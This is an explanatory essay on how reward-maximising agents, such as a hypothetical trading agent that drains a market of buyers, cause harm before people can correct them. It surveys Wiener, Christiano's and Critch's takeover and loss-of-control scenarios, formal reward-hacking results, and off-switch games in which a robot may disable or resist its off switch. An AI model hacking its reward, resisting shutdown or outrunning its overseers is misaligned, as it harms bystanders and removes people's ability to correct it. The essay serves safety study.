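# Harm from reward-maximising agents when human correction comes too late

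## What the failure is and where the idea comes from

A reward-maximising agent is a computer program that chooses its actions to make a numerical score, its reward, as large as possible. It can keep scoring well while it damages something the score leaves out, and the people in charge may not notice, or manage to act, until the damage is large or permanent. This is easiest to see in trading, because prices move in fractions of a second and exchanges record every order.

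In an invented example, a fund runs an agent whose reward is its trading profit, recalculated every second at current prices. At 10:00 the agent starts to short the shares of a mid-sized company, selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Buy orders for 200,000 shares stand within one per cent of the price. The first sales use up some of those orders, the price slips, and a few cautious buyers withdraw. With fewer buyers left, the next sale of the same size lowers the price more, and the agent's whole short position gains, so it sells again. By 10:03 buy orders for only 9,000 shares remain. Savers whose brokers hold standing instructions to sell below a certain price are now selling into an almost empty market, and the agent buys back shares from them. The fund's risk desk sees a large profit on its screen. The exchange telephones at 10:06, but the fund takes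 five more minutes to find someone with the authority to stop the agent. By then the savers have sold at half the morning's price.

An agent can cause this harm without being malicious or especially clever. In *Monsters in the deep*, a speech he gave as an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, Jonathan Hall (2024) pointed out that a trader who studies supply and demand will sell an asset that is already cheap if she expects more selling to come. A neural network rewarded for returns could learn to do the same, and to amplify a shock because doing so is profitable. Hall stressed that he was describing a possible future and had not seen such agents in the markets of 2024.

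### Four conditions

The case combines four conditions:

1. The reward omits something that matters, here whether anyone is left to buy.
2. Reward keeps arriving while the harm goes on.
3. The harm grows faster than the responsible people can respond.
4. The harm spreads to others, or nobody can undo it.

Removing any one of them makes the outcome milder. If the reward included a penalty for every buy order the agent used up, the agent's own pursuit of the score would slow it down as the market thinned, even if no human stepped in. The penalty would work only as well as its measure, which would miss buyers who left before anyone traded with them. If the fund owned the shares instead of shorting them, each sale would lower the value of its remaining shares. The fund would then show a loss, and both the agent and the risk desk would have a reason to stop.

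If the same drain took three weeks, it would be an ordinary software fault, because somebody would ask why the stock had become so hard to trade and an engineer would change the agent. If the exchange could cancel every trade since 10:00 and restore everyone's position, an intervention at 10:11 would be late but would still undo all the harm.

Objective specification, which means stating what an agent should achieve and avoid in a form it can optimise, targets the first condition, and faster correction targets the third. The fourth is harder for a single firm to address because it depends on how the firm connects to everyone else. Systemic harm is harm that spreads through a shared system, such as a market, to parties who did not deploy the agent. It often spreads by cascade, a chain in which each agent's action triggers more actions of the same kind by others. For example, one sale lowers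 the price, which triggers a sale by someone else, and so on.

### Reward, correction and delay

Presumably the fund wants profit that lasts, in a market that still works next week. Profit in the current second is a proxy reward, meaning a reward that measures only part of what people want, or a stand-in for it. Hall observed that an agent targets whatever measure its designers put into the reward, so a proxy that fits its purpose well at first can later stop serving it. Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward by means the designers did not want. Whether the trading agent is doing this depends on who is judging, since a fund that welcomes profit from any legal source may not object, but the savers do. Hall describes the gap as one between traders, who each want return, and the public, which wants a stable and efficient market. Even a reward that captured the fund's wishes perfectly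 could omit the savers' interests.

Corrective feedback is information or action from the people responsible that changes or stops what the agent does. It is distinct from reward and can conflict with it. At 10:06, for example, the profit figure was favourable but the telephone call was not. Designers can turn corrective feedback into reward, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Hall described. A person repeatedly picks the better of two outputs, and training shifts the agent towards what that person prefers. But the evaluator's approval then becomes the score, which has its own gaps, and Hall warned that the method's users do not know what reward function they end up with.

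Correction delay is the time from the start of harm to effective intervention, including the time needed for detection, decision and action. In the invented case it is eleven minutes, with six for detection and five for decision and action. Whether that is long depends on how fast the harm grows. Damage that doubles every minute grows about two-thousandfold in eleven minutes, while damage that doubles every week hardly changes. Control theory describes this relationship precisely.

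Several devices are meant to shorten the delay or limit the harm done during it. A monitor is a person or program that watches an agent's actions and can raise an alarm or block them. A kill switch immediately stops an agent or cancels all its pending actions. Both still depend on a person or program recognising trouble. A hard limit restricts actions or losses from outside the agent, which cannot override it. A circuit breaker automatically pauses activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. With these last two, people decide in advance when the agent should be stopped. Hall wanted trading algorithms to have both internal stop limits and human oversight with a kill switch, because he thought nobody could make their behaviour fully predictable.

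### Three kinds of agent

Three kinds of program do this sort of damage, and only one of them literally "keeps receiving reward", although people often describe harmful agents that way.

An online learner keeps updating from reward while it is in use. If draining the market of buyers raises profit in the morning, the update makes the agent more likely to drain it again that afternoon, so the harmful behaviour can strengthen with each success. Reuters (2024), reporting Hall's speech, described trading agents like this, which their human colleagues only partly understand because the agents can change while running. Learning in use can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new lessons completely overwrite old ones.

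A policy is the mapping from what an agent observes to what it does. A frozen policy has been trained on reward and no longer updates. Language models working as agents usually have frozen policies. Even when such an agent earns money for its owner, the network receives no reward and does not change. The agent continues the behaviour that scored well in training, and may do so even when that behaviour is no longer profitable. If its operator shows it the running profit, it can adapt for as long as the figure stays in view, but the profit is then an observation and does not retrain the network.

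A fixed program follows a rule that a person wrote, such as "sell until the position is gone, at a set share of the market's volume". It has no reward and nobody trained it, but it can still drain a market's liquidity. US regulators identified a large sell order from roughly this kind of program as central to the flash crash of May 2010. For fixed programs and frozen policies, the second condition holds only loosely, in that the behaviour continues because nothing in the agent's situation counts against it.

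The differences affect how each system is repaired. A better reward changes an online learner gradually, as new experience comes in. It has no effect on a frozen policy until someone retrains and replaces it, and it is irrelevant to a fixed program, whose owner has to rewrite the rule. In an emergency, someone has to stop the system, whichever of the three it is. Hall said he understood that firms were already compromising by using deep learning to discover trading signals and traditional, more predictable algorithms to carry them out.

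### Machines that outrun their operators

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the classic statement of the problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a *Science* article that grew out of a lecture he had given the previous December. Writers on AI usually quote its warning to be sure of the purpose one puts into a machine, but the premises that led him to that warning are at least as interesting.

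Wiener argued that machines can outdo people at a task without being more intelligent, because over a limited range of operation they act far faster and more precisely. He conceded that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, sooner or later, but if they understand it only long after it has finished its task, their criticism comes too late to matter. Learning makes this problem worse. Wiener cited checkers programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, could beat the people who had programmed them, and he argued that such techniques deprive designers and operators of an effective grasp of how the machine reaches its conclusions.

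Wiener's third premise is that human action is feedback action. To avert a disaster, a person needs both the power to change the machine's course and the information that it is time to do so. Wiener compared an operator without that information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves are sound but who falls over because he cannot sense his body's position. An off switch does not help an operator who cannot tell when to use it. The owner of an automated bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may go bankrupt from making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

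Nothing in the bottle factory happens fast. Bottles accumulate over months, and the owner fails because news of the glut reaches him even more slowly. Near the end of the article, Wiener made the general point that trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is quicker.

Wiener turns to purpose only after this. He argues that machine and owner are foreign to each other, and that an owner who does not fully communicate what he wants should expect unsatisfactory results. He illustrates this with "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money for his son's death. A more practical illustration is a machine that learns to direct a war from war games. The rules for winning the game are in effect a proxy reward, and if they differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national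 survival.

Wiener concluded in 1960 that if a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that people lack the data to intervene before the action is complete, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He did not claim that anyone could be sure. His warning also implies that people who cannot be sure of the purpose should not start a machine they cannot interrupt. He also asked that understanding of machines develop in step with their performance, so his argument already contained both remedies, a better objective and quicker correction. He offered little on cases where correction comes in time to prevent only some of the harm.

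Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, objected in the same journal that September. In a passage reproduced by Today in Science History, he wrote that a machine has no will, and that its apparent intentions are those its programmer specified in advance or ones derived from them. This objection has some force against talk of machines that escape their makers, but it doesn't address the bottle factory, where the machine does exactly what its owner asked.

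### Correction that slips away

Wiener was thinking of one machine with one operator. Two later writers extended the problem to a whole economy, which nobody is in a position to switch off.

Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly and badly for the rest. For example, it is easier to measure a fall in reported crimes than to measure whether crime has been prevented. He argued that machine learning will widen the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal, because it can search an enormous number of strategies. In his account, society will build proxies for what it cares about, but pursuing them will eventually stop serving those goals: police forces will reduce complaints by suppressing them, and companies will raise profits by manipulating their customers. People will correct these problems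 "for a while" by improving the proxies and adding restrictions. But correction will become so complex that it too requires trial and error against an easily measured target, and eventually many optimisers with simple goals will collectively resist any large attempt at repair. There may be no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

The second half of the 2019 essay describes a more abrupt failure. Training may produce systems that seek influence, because scoring well helps a system gain influence. After a shock such as a war or a serious cyberattack, a few automated systems fail, their failures worsen the disturbance, and other systems then fail too, until people cannot recover. Christiano added that a society good at catching small failures early may never see a medium-sized one as a warning, and so may never mount a serious response.

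Two years later he wrote a companion piece, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), in which people do nearly everything right. A financial adviser program puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, so developers train later versions to treat eventually discovered fraud as a large penalty. A factory colludes with its auditors, so people audit the auditors. After each failure, people improve the reward and add sensors. Correction finally fails when machines have built most of the sensors and humans can no longer tell real warnings from spurious ones. Thinking up new safeguards was always slow, and by then it is "hopelessly slow". The story challenges both remedies, because people in it improve the objective continually and correction works for years. It is a thought experiment, set in a world where alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do what people want, is somewhat harder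 than he expected.

That companion piece had much in common with *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which the AI researcher Andrew Critch had published a week earlier (2021). In his main story, the "Production Web", companies adopt software that automates management because those that hold back fall behind. Automated companies trade with one another ever faster and abandon human-run banks for digital currencies, which removes the paper trail that auditors would need. Goods are abundant and cheap, so regulators applying competition law, which tests for harm to consumers, find none. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies for their basic needs and cannot shut them down.

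Critch then retold the story with different details. Engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate themselves instead of losing their customers, and the ending is the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to play out whichever agents carry out the steps, much as a group walking to a restaurant arrives there no matter who is in front. Competitive pressure keeps the process on course, so fixing or switching off one company's system may achieve little. In another of his stories, a "flash war", two countries threaten each other with annihilation and one country's detection system malfunctions. In one version the system retaliates automatically, and in another a human team makes the decision using the system's false information. Both versions end in the same war. As in the 1960 ataxia example, the human team has the authority it needs but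 lacks accurate information.

The stories assume that markets quickly reward efficient firms and severely punish inefficient ones. One reviewer of Critch's post thought this assumption was the stories' weakest point, because large firms can remain inefficient for a long time and customers can revolt.

### Alignment or coordination

Christiano was the main critic in the long argument that followed in the comments under the post. He asked how the shareholders could end up with nothing if each company's software really served them. An honest automated chief executive, he argued, would explain to the board where things were heading. He thought the story showed systems that were not doing what their owners wanted, which is the standard alignment failure. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, made a similar objection and added that well-aligned systems could themselves help to design ways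 to cooperate. Carl Shulman argued that aligned advisers would warn the great powers of their impending deaths, and that there are few enough of these powers to reach a bargain, which they would be strong enough to enforce.

Critch answered by describing how a company's board gives up correcting its automated executive. At first the executive checks in regularly and the directors adjust its course. The check-ins slow the company down, rivals pull ahead, and the directors tell the executive to proceed without checking in. They may do this even after it warns that its decisions will drift from their wishes. Every board would prefer that all boards stopped doing this, but they have no agreement to stop. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree, in which small shortfalls compound. For example, a system that is right with probability 0.9999 at each step is almost certain to go wrong at least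 once in a million steps.

Christiano would not call that executive nearly aligned. In his view, a system that stays faithful only under daily checks that prevent it from competing is a central example of misalignment. The two men agreed about much of what happens in the story but disagreed about what an agent owes the people it acts for when supervision becomes too slow. Critch thought the failure was that the boards never made an agreement, while Christiano thought it was that the agent needed the supervision.

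They also disagreed about how much an actor loses by continuing to care about people. Christiano thought the loss was very small. He estimated that if everyone else reinvests 99 per cent of income and one actor reinvests 95 per cent, that actor's share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows ten-thousandfold. (If growth is simply proportional to saving, the loss is nearer a third, which helps his case.) Critch replied that the danger lies in the early stages, when small advantages accumulate without alarming a regulator. He put the chance of a race between cultures that ends in human extinction this century at 10 per cent or more, though neither his figure nor Christiano's is based on data.

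Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange for his *Alignment Newsletter*, judged that both failures contribute and that the story would stop being plausible if people mostly fixed either one. Critch agreed. Their reading seems right, so the remaining disagreement is about where an extra researcher would do the most good. The thread also shows, for the four conditions, that correction delay need not be a fixed property of people and machines. Competition can lengthen it with the full consent of those who will later need to intervene.

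Christiano's more recent statements also allow for this. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he described people delegating so much that they would eventually be unable to reverse it. By November 2026 his time scale was much shorter. Paul Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reported him telling a Toronto audience that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In a lecture that Alice Gibbs (2026) covered for *Newsweek* in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he said that an AI system resisting a shutdown could create confusion about whether the AI, the government or a technology company was at fault. According to Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, the introduction to a podcast interview, he wants laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal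 a superintelligent system partway through its development, and the laboratories could then no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

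## Formal results on rewards that leave something out

Wiener asked people to be sure that a machine's purpose is the one they want. Researchers have since worked out mathematically what can happen when the purpose is correct but incomplete. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about a person, an agent and a world with limited resources, and most later work extends or disputes it.

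### The incomplete-proxy theorem

The person in the model cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are finite, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. She cannot write down everything she cares about, so the agent's reward counts only some of the attributes. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The agent can take any route, but it changes the world bit by bit and eventually makes the reward as high as possible.

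If this process converges, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its minimum. The proof is that if any of these attributes stayed above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the reward counts, and score higher.

That need not be a disaster, since some floors are tolerable, but the main theorem gives a condition under which it is. The condition, compactness, is that for any chosen level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is closed and bounded. A large enough change in any direction then makes the world either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. Diminishing returns usually ensure this. Call the states in this set acceptable. Even from the acceptable state with the highest reward, the agent can take a little from an omitted attribute and add to a counted one, which raises the reward above that of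 any acceptable state. An agent that maximises the reward must therefore end up in a state worse than the chosen level. Because this holds for any level, true utility can end up arbitrarily low, provided the floor under the omitted attribute is low enough. The theorem also shows that where compactness fails, some incomplete reward avoids this outcome.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrated the problem with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls steeply, and the same happens whichever two attributes they reward. The early rise is a problem for anyone supervising such a system, because the first evidence is favourable.

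### A budget shared by two goods

In a smaller example, a budget of 10 is split between two goods, a and b. True utility is ln a + ln b, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The reward counts only a. The agent starts at (5, 5) and moves one unit from b to a at each step, so utility after t steps is ln(25 − t²).

| Step | Reward (a) | b | True utility | Lost in this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
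| 0 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 | – |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 3.18 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 3.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 2.77 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 0.58 |

As t approaches 5, utility falls without limit, while the reward rises by one at every step. The fourth step lowers utility about fourteen times as much as the first. After one step, the loss is small enough to be mistaken for noise, and by the time it is obvious, little of b is left to save.

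The example fits the theorem exactly if the attributes are the logarithms of the two goods, because utility is then the sum of these logarithms and the logarithm of b has no lower bound.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem's weak point is its assumption about floors. Neth (2026) objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem shows only that harm would follow if floors were low, which they may not be. His example is the two-good budget in different units, with a budget of 20, at least one unit of each good, and utility equal to the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the two amounts. If the starting point is four units of each good, with twelve unspent, an agent rewarded for *a* alone finishes with 19 units of *a* and one of *b*, and utility rises from 4 to about 4.25. If the starting point is eight units of each, utility falls from 6 to the same 4.25, so whether the incomplete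 reward does harm depends on how good the starting point was.

Neth also thought the compactness condition too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a worst possible value. Compressing the same utility onto a scale from 0 to 1 leaves the ranking of outcomes and the agent's behaviour unchanged, but the theorem no longer applies. He also noted that the theorem describes only the long run and gives no rate, which people would need to know to step in before the damage is done.

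These objections seem right, and they limit what the theorem supports. An incomplete reward does not protect the things it omits. How much harm follows, and how soon, depends on facts about the world that the theorem assumes.

### Rewards that count everything

A reward that counts everything the person cares about can still lead to a bad outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that rise with every attribute the person cares about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. An agent maximising such a reward ends on the frontier, where one attribute can increase only at another's expense. But if the possible states are bounded, then for any point on that frontier, however bad, some reward of this kind will lead the agent there. In the two-good example, a reward of 9 ln a + ln b counts both goods and still takes the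 agent to (9, 1), the same point it reached at step four. The paper's own example is a restaurant agent that is rewarded for both meals served and customer satisfaction and may sacrifice satisfaction completely.

Cross and colleagues also proved that a reward can match true value almost everywhere and still lead a strong enough optimiser to the worst possible state. However small the permitted disagreement, they could add a thin spike of reward at that state, which the optimiser would find. They acknowledged that the proof shows only that such rewards exist, that it gives no estimate of how often training would produce one, and that the spiked reward is not a natural one.

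*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a more natural mistake, in which the designer gives a large reward for reaching a goal and also a small one for reaching an intermediate step. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a long time in an ordinary state that gives little reward, so it may get a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate step for good.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a lower bound on how much information a designer must give a very capable agent to make a fixed, outcome-based reward safe. The bound is D/p bits, where p is the best average chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, and D grows with the gap between the safety threshold and what an agent achieves by maximising a meaningless reward. The designer has to describe a great many safe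 outcomes because most of them will turn out to be unattainable. For a coding agent that runs an electricity grid, Marklund and colleagues guessed that each outcome would take terabytes to describe and that the designer would have to describe millions or billions of them.

The conclusion depends heavily on those guesses. With a safety threshold of 0.5, a meaningless-reward baseline of 0.01 and p at one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is no obstacle. The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about another. Marklund and colleagues relaxed this assumption by grouping outcomes that share a value, and argued that the bound would stay large, but left a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work. Their other main result, which is more hopeful, is that with even a few bits of information about what people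 want, some reward will improve on doing nothing useful if the agent optimises it only weakly.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter test, under which a proxy reward is hackable if any change of policy could raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen, because a higher-scoring choice of rooms never leaves fewer rooms clean. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

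The robot has only eight possible policies. If an agent can instead vary its behaviour continuously, for example by choosing actions with any probability, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of behaviours. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy does not help, because small changes in every direction are still possible among them.

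Skalse and colleagues conceded that their definition is arguably too strict, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and the two-good budget shows why. Suppose the agent starts at (2, 8), is still rewarded for a, and cannot raise a above 5. Among fixed allocations between the start and the limit, more a always means more utility, which rises from 2.77 to 3.22. This no longer holds if the agent can gamble. An even chance of a = 2 or a = 5 gives an average reward of 3.5 and an average utility of 3.00, while a certain a = 3.4 gives a lower reward but a higher utility of 3.11. The reward therefore counts as hackable, even though no choice between the start and the limit leaves anyone worse off than at the start.

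Earlier work proved that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in that proof, which fails when the policies differ along only a single line of behaviour. It also extends the negative results to agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment. Such an agent can rank two policies in the wrong order even if its reward is perfect. This is practically unavoidable on large sets of policies, and cutting the set down to a finite list does not guarantee that the agent will avoid it. A short planning horizon does help, and the paper bounds the error within that horizon.

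Two other results are more encouraging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only two policies, a trusted reference and the best policy under the repaired reward, and proves that switching between them cannot raise the repaired reward while lowering the true one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a more accurate reward isn't always better to train on. Under a standard training method, an agent can get stuck on mediocre outputs for an arbitrarily long time, and a reward that wrongly scores those outputs as bad moves it past them.

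### Holding the rest of the world still

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offered two remedies. The first forbids the agent from changing anything the reward omits. If the agent obeys, and the reward values the counted attributes correctly, every gain in reward is a gain in utility. In Neth's example with four units of each good and twelve unspent, the agent keeps b at 4 and raises a to 16, which brings utility to 6, compared with 4.25 when it is free to drain b. From (5, 5) with the budget fully spent, the agent can do nothing, which is correct because that split is already the best one.

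The difficulty is to forbid changes to things nobody has listed. Impact penalties try to do this indirectly, by charging the agent for large effects in general. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) builds on a measure of how readily an agent can get from one state of the world to another. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) looks instead at how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. Before each action, the agent compares its prospects on those goals if it acts with its prospects under a baseline action, such as doing nothing. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sets out the method, the reward becomes

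R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s),

where s is the state, a the action, and the penalty adds up the changes in those prospects, whether up or down. The scale makes the penalty comparable across situations, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The goals need not include the thing people actually want to protect. An agent that drains a market of buyers also damages its own ability to do many other things there, so even a loosely chosen set might register the harm. A doctoral thesis on the method, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that it scales to complex environments.

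But a penalty of this kind does not distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones. Suppose the agent in the two-good example loses λ in reward for each unit by which b changes. If λ is below 1, each transfer still yields a net reward, so the agent drains b completely. If λ is above 1, the agent never moves, which is right at (5, 5) but wrong at (2, 8), where moving three units from b to a would help. No single value of λ gives the right behaviour from both starting points. The penalty also applies to each agent separately, so a hundred agents could each stay under the level that stops them and together do a great deal of damage.

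### Updating the reward in time

The second remedy is to let the person change the reward as the world changes. At regular intervals she looks at the state of the world and then keeps the reward, replaces it or switches the agent off. She should reward the attributes where an extra unit of resources currently adds most to her utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this gain per unit "sensitivity".

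They also worked out how often the human must update the reward. Each state has a neighbourhood in which a gain in the current reward is still a gain in true utility. The agent's top speed multiplied by the time between updates must be smaller than the distance to the edge of that neighbourhood, so an agent with twice the top speed needs updates twice as often.

In the two-good budget, an agent that starts at (5 − d, 5 + d) with the reward on a keeps utility above its starting value until it has moved 2d units. At one unit per step, the person has six steps from (2, 8), two from (4, 6) and a fifth of a step from (4.9, 5.1). The time available shrinks towards zero as the starting split improves. At (5, 5) utility is equally sensitive to both goods and the guarantee no longer holds, because no reward on one good alone can raise utility and the only correct instruction is to stop. The worked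 example above began at (5, 5), so every step did harm.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies language models that choose among outputs by a proxy score. It shows that as selection grows stronger, true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction once, at what the paper calls the hacking threshold. Because there is only one such threshold, a supervisor who notices true reward falling after it can weaken the selection to reverse the decline, but she needs some measure of true reward to notice it.

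The guarantee of improvement assumes an efficient agent, one that takes from b only what it needs to add to a. If the agent may waste resources, it could destroy a vast amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in reward, and the best guaranteed result is then zero benefit, achieved by switching the agent off at once. The model also assumes that the person sees the world perfectly and that each instruction takes effect immediately, so the only delay is the gap between updates. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, with both remedies together, the world converges to the best feasible state.

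### Treating the reward as evidence

An agent could do some of this correction itself if it did not take its reward literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method in which the agent treats the reward it received as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the situations she had in mind. The agent assumes that she probably chose a reward that produces good behaviour in those situations. Formally, the probability that she chooses a given proxy reward is proportional to e raised to β times the true reward that the proxy's behaviour would earn in training, where β represents her competence as a designer. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to infer a range of possible true rewards.

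The method was tested in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and staying off the grass, and trains it on a map that is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test map is 5 per cent lava, which the designer forgot to account for. A robot that follows the reward literally may drive into the lava. A reward forbidding lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the inverse-design robot cannot infer whether lava is harmless. It plans for the worst of the plausible rewards and avoids the lava. This also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava, but it worked much less well when a classifier had first sorted the terrain into the three types seen in training.

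Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged the main drawback, which is that such a robot also avoids pleasant surprises, like an unexpected pot of gold. In the two-good example, if b never varied in training, the agent would refuse to touch b from (5, 5), which is correct, but it would also refuse from (2, 8), where it should not. The method also needs something close to the true reward among the possibilities it considers, and its simple model of designers' errors leaves out systematic ones. For example, if the designer overlooked a fall in b during training, the agent would take her silence as approval.

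The agent can avoid this caution by asking the designer about the reward. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) had the agent ask her a series of questions, each a choice between possible rewards, and this substantially outperformed the original method in new environments. It also makes the agent rely on a person again, and she takes time to answer.

### Asking first, and what waiting costs

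*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when an agent has reason to ask a human before acting. In its model, a robot wants what the human wants but is unsure how much she would value a proposed action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which has a value of zero, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose a robot believes an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot first asks a human who knows which case she is in, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot gains 4 by leaving her able to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human this gain is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks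 the action could be either good or bad.

The result weakens as the human becomes less reliable. If she makes the right choice with probability q in either case, asking is worth 12q − 4, so it beats acting only when q exceeds two thirds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that five summary statistics determine the robot's choice.

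A designer who makes the robot more uncertain about what the human wants than the evidence warrants gets a more deferential but less useful robot. If the robot has another way to learn what the human wants, it may prefer to disable its off switch, find out and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises Ryan Carey's objection that a robot with mistaken prior beliefs about human values or rationality can resist correction even within the framework meant to prevent such resistance. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that accepting correction and producing a net benefit are logically independent, so even a deferential robot may do no good.

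The original game has no penalty for waiting. With a penalty of c, asking is worth 8 − c, so an agent that maximises expected value stops asking once c exceeds 4. If the penalty is 1 per minute, the agent will wait up to four minutes for an answer. The fund in the opening example needed five minutes just to find someone with the authority to decide. Faster human responses would therefore both shorten the harm and give the agent a reason to ask.

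The threshold of 4 is the agent's estimate of the probability of the bad case, 0.2, multiplied by its estimate of the loss, 20. An agent that puts the probability at 0.01 will stop asking once the loss from waiting exceeds 0.2. The agent also counts only losses to the human it serves. If 15 of the 20 fall on strangers, the threshold drops to 1, and the agent sometimes doesn't ask when everyone affected, taken together, would have wanted it to. Faster replies would reduce this problem but not remove it, because the objective still leaves out losses to strangers.

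More recent models include such costs explicitly. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking over many steps and includes the original game as a special case. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) assigns a cost to the agent for asking and to the human for checking, and gives each of them private information. In its simplest case, an agent that always asks does worse than one that asks only when it sees a warning sign. A request made every time carries no information, so the human is interrupted and then either approves every proposal or blocks the good ones along with the bad.

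## Formal results on correction that arrives late

In the version of the off-switch game that penalises waiting, every minute of waiting carries the same penalty. But many harms grow while people wait, so the last minutes of a delay do far more damage than the first.

### When harm outgrows detection

Suppose harm starts at h₀ and grows at rate g, so that after t minutes it has reached h₀e^(gt). Somebody may notice and stop it at any moment, with the same chance λ per minute however long it has been going on. The probability that the harm is still running after t minutes is then e^(−λt). Averaging over every possible stopping time gives an expected final harm of

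h₀ · λ / (λ − g)

as long as λ is larger than g. If it isn't, the average is infinite. Long-running incidents are still rare in that case, but their harm grows at least as fast as their probability shrinks.

The table shows harm that doubles every 10 minutes (g is about 0.069 per minute) as a multiple of its initial size. The third column shows the multiple if growth stops at 1,000 times the initial harm.

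| Mean time to detection | Average harm, no cap | Average harm, capped at 1,000 | Chance that harm passes 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 in 590,000 |
| 12 minutes | 5.9 | 4.7 | 1 in 250 |
| 20 minutes | no finite average | 22 | 1 in 28 |

Average harm is no longer finite once the mean detection time reaches 1/g, or 14.4 minutes. With a mean of 12 minutes, half of all incidents end within 8.3 minutes, before the harm has doubled, so a firm that judged its monitoring by typical incidents would be satisfied with it. The average depends mainly on rare, long incidents. If detection always took 12 minutes, harm would reach only 2.3 times its initial size, so a dependable monitor can limit harm better than one that is faster on average but sometimes takes an hour to detect a problem. Deciding and acting add further delay. Taking five minutes to find someone with authority, as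 at the fund in the opening example, multiplies every uncapped figure by 1.4.

This illustration uses invented numbers. Real harm stops growing when the buy orders run out, the firm's capital is gone or a hard limit takes effect. Such a cap matters most when detection is slow. If detection takes 20 minutes on average, raising the cap from 1,000 to a million times the initial harm increases average harm from 22 to about 166 times the initial harm. If detection takes 5 minutes on average, the same change barely affects average harm. Real detection also tends to get easier as harm grows, unless the harm shows up on the risk desk's screen as profit. A firm can raise λ by making its alarms more sensitive, but it then has more false alarms to deal with.

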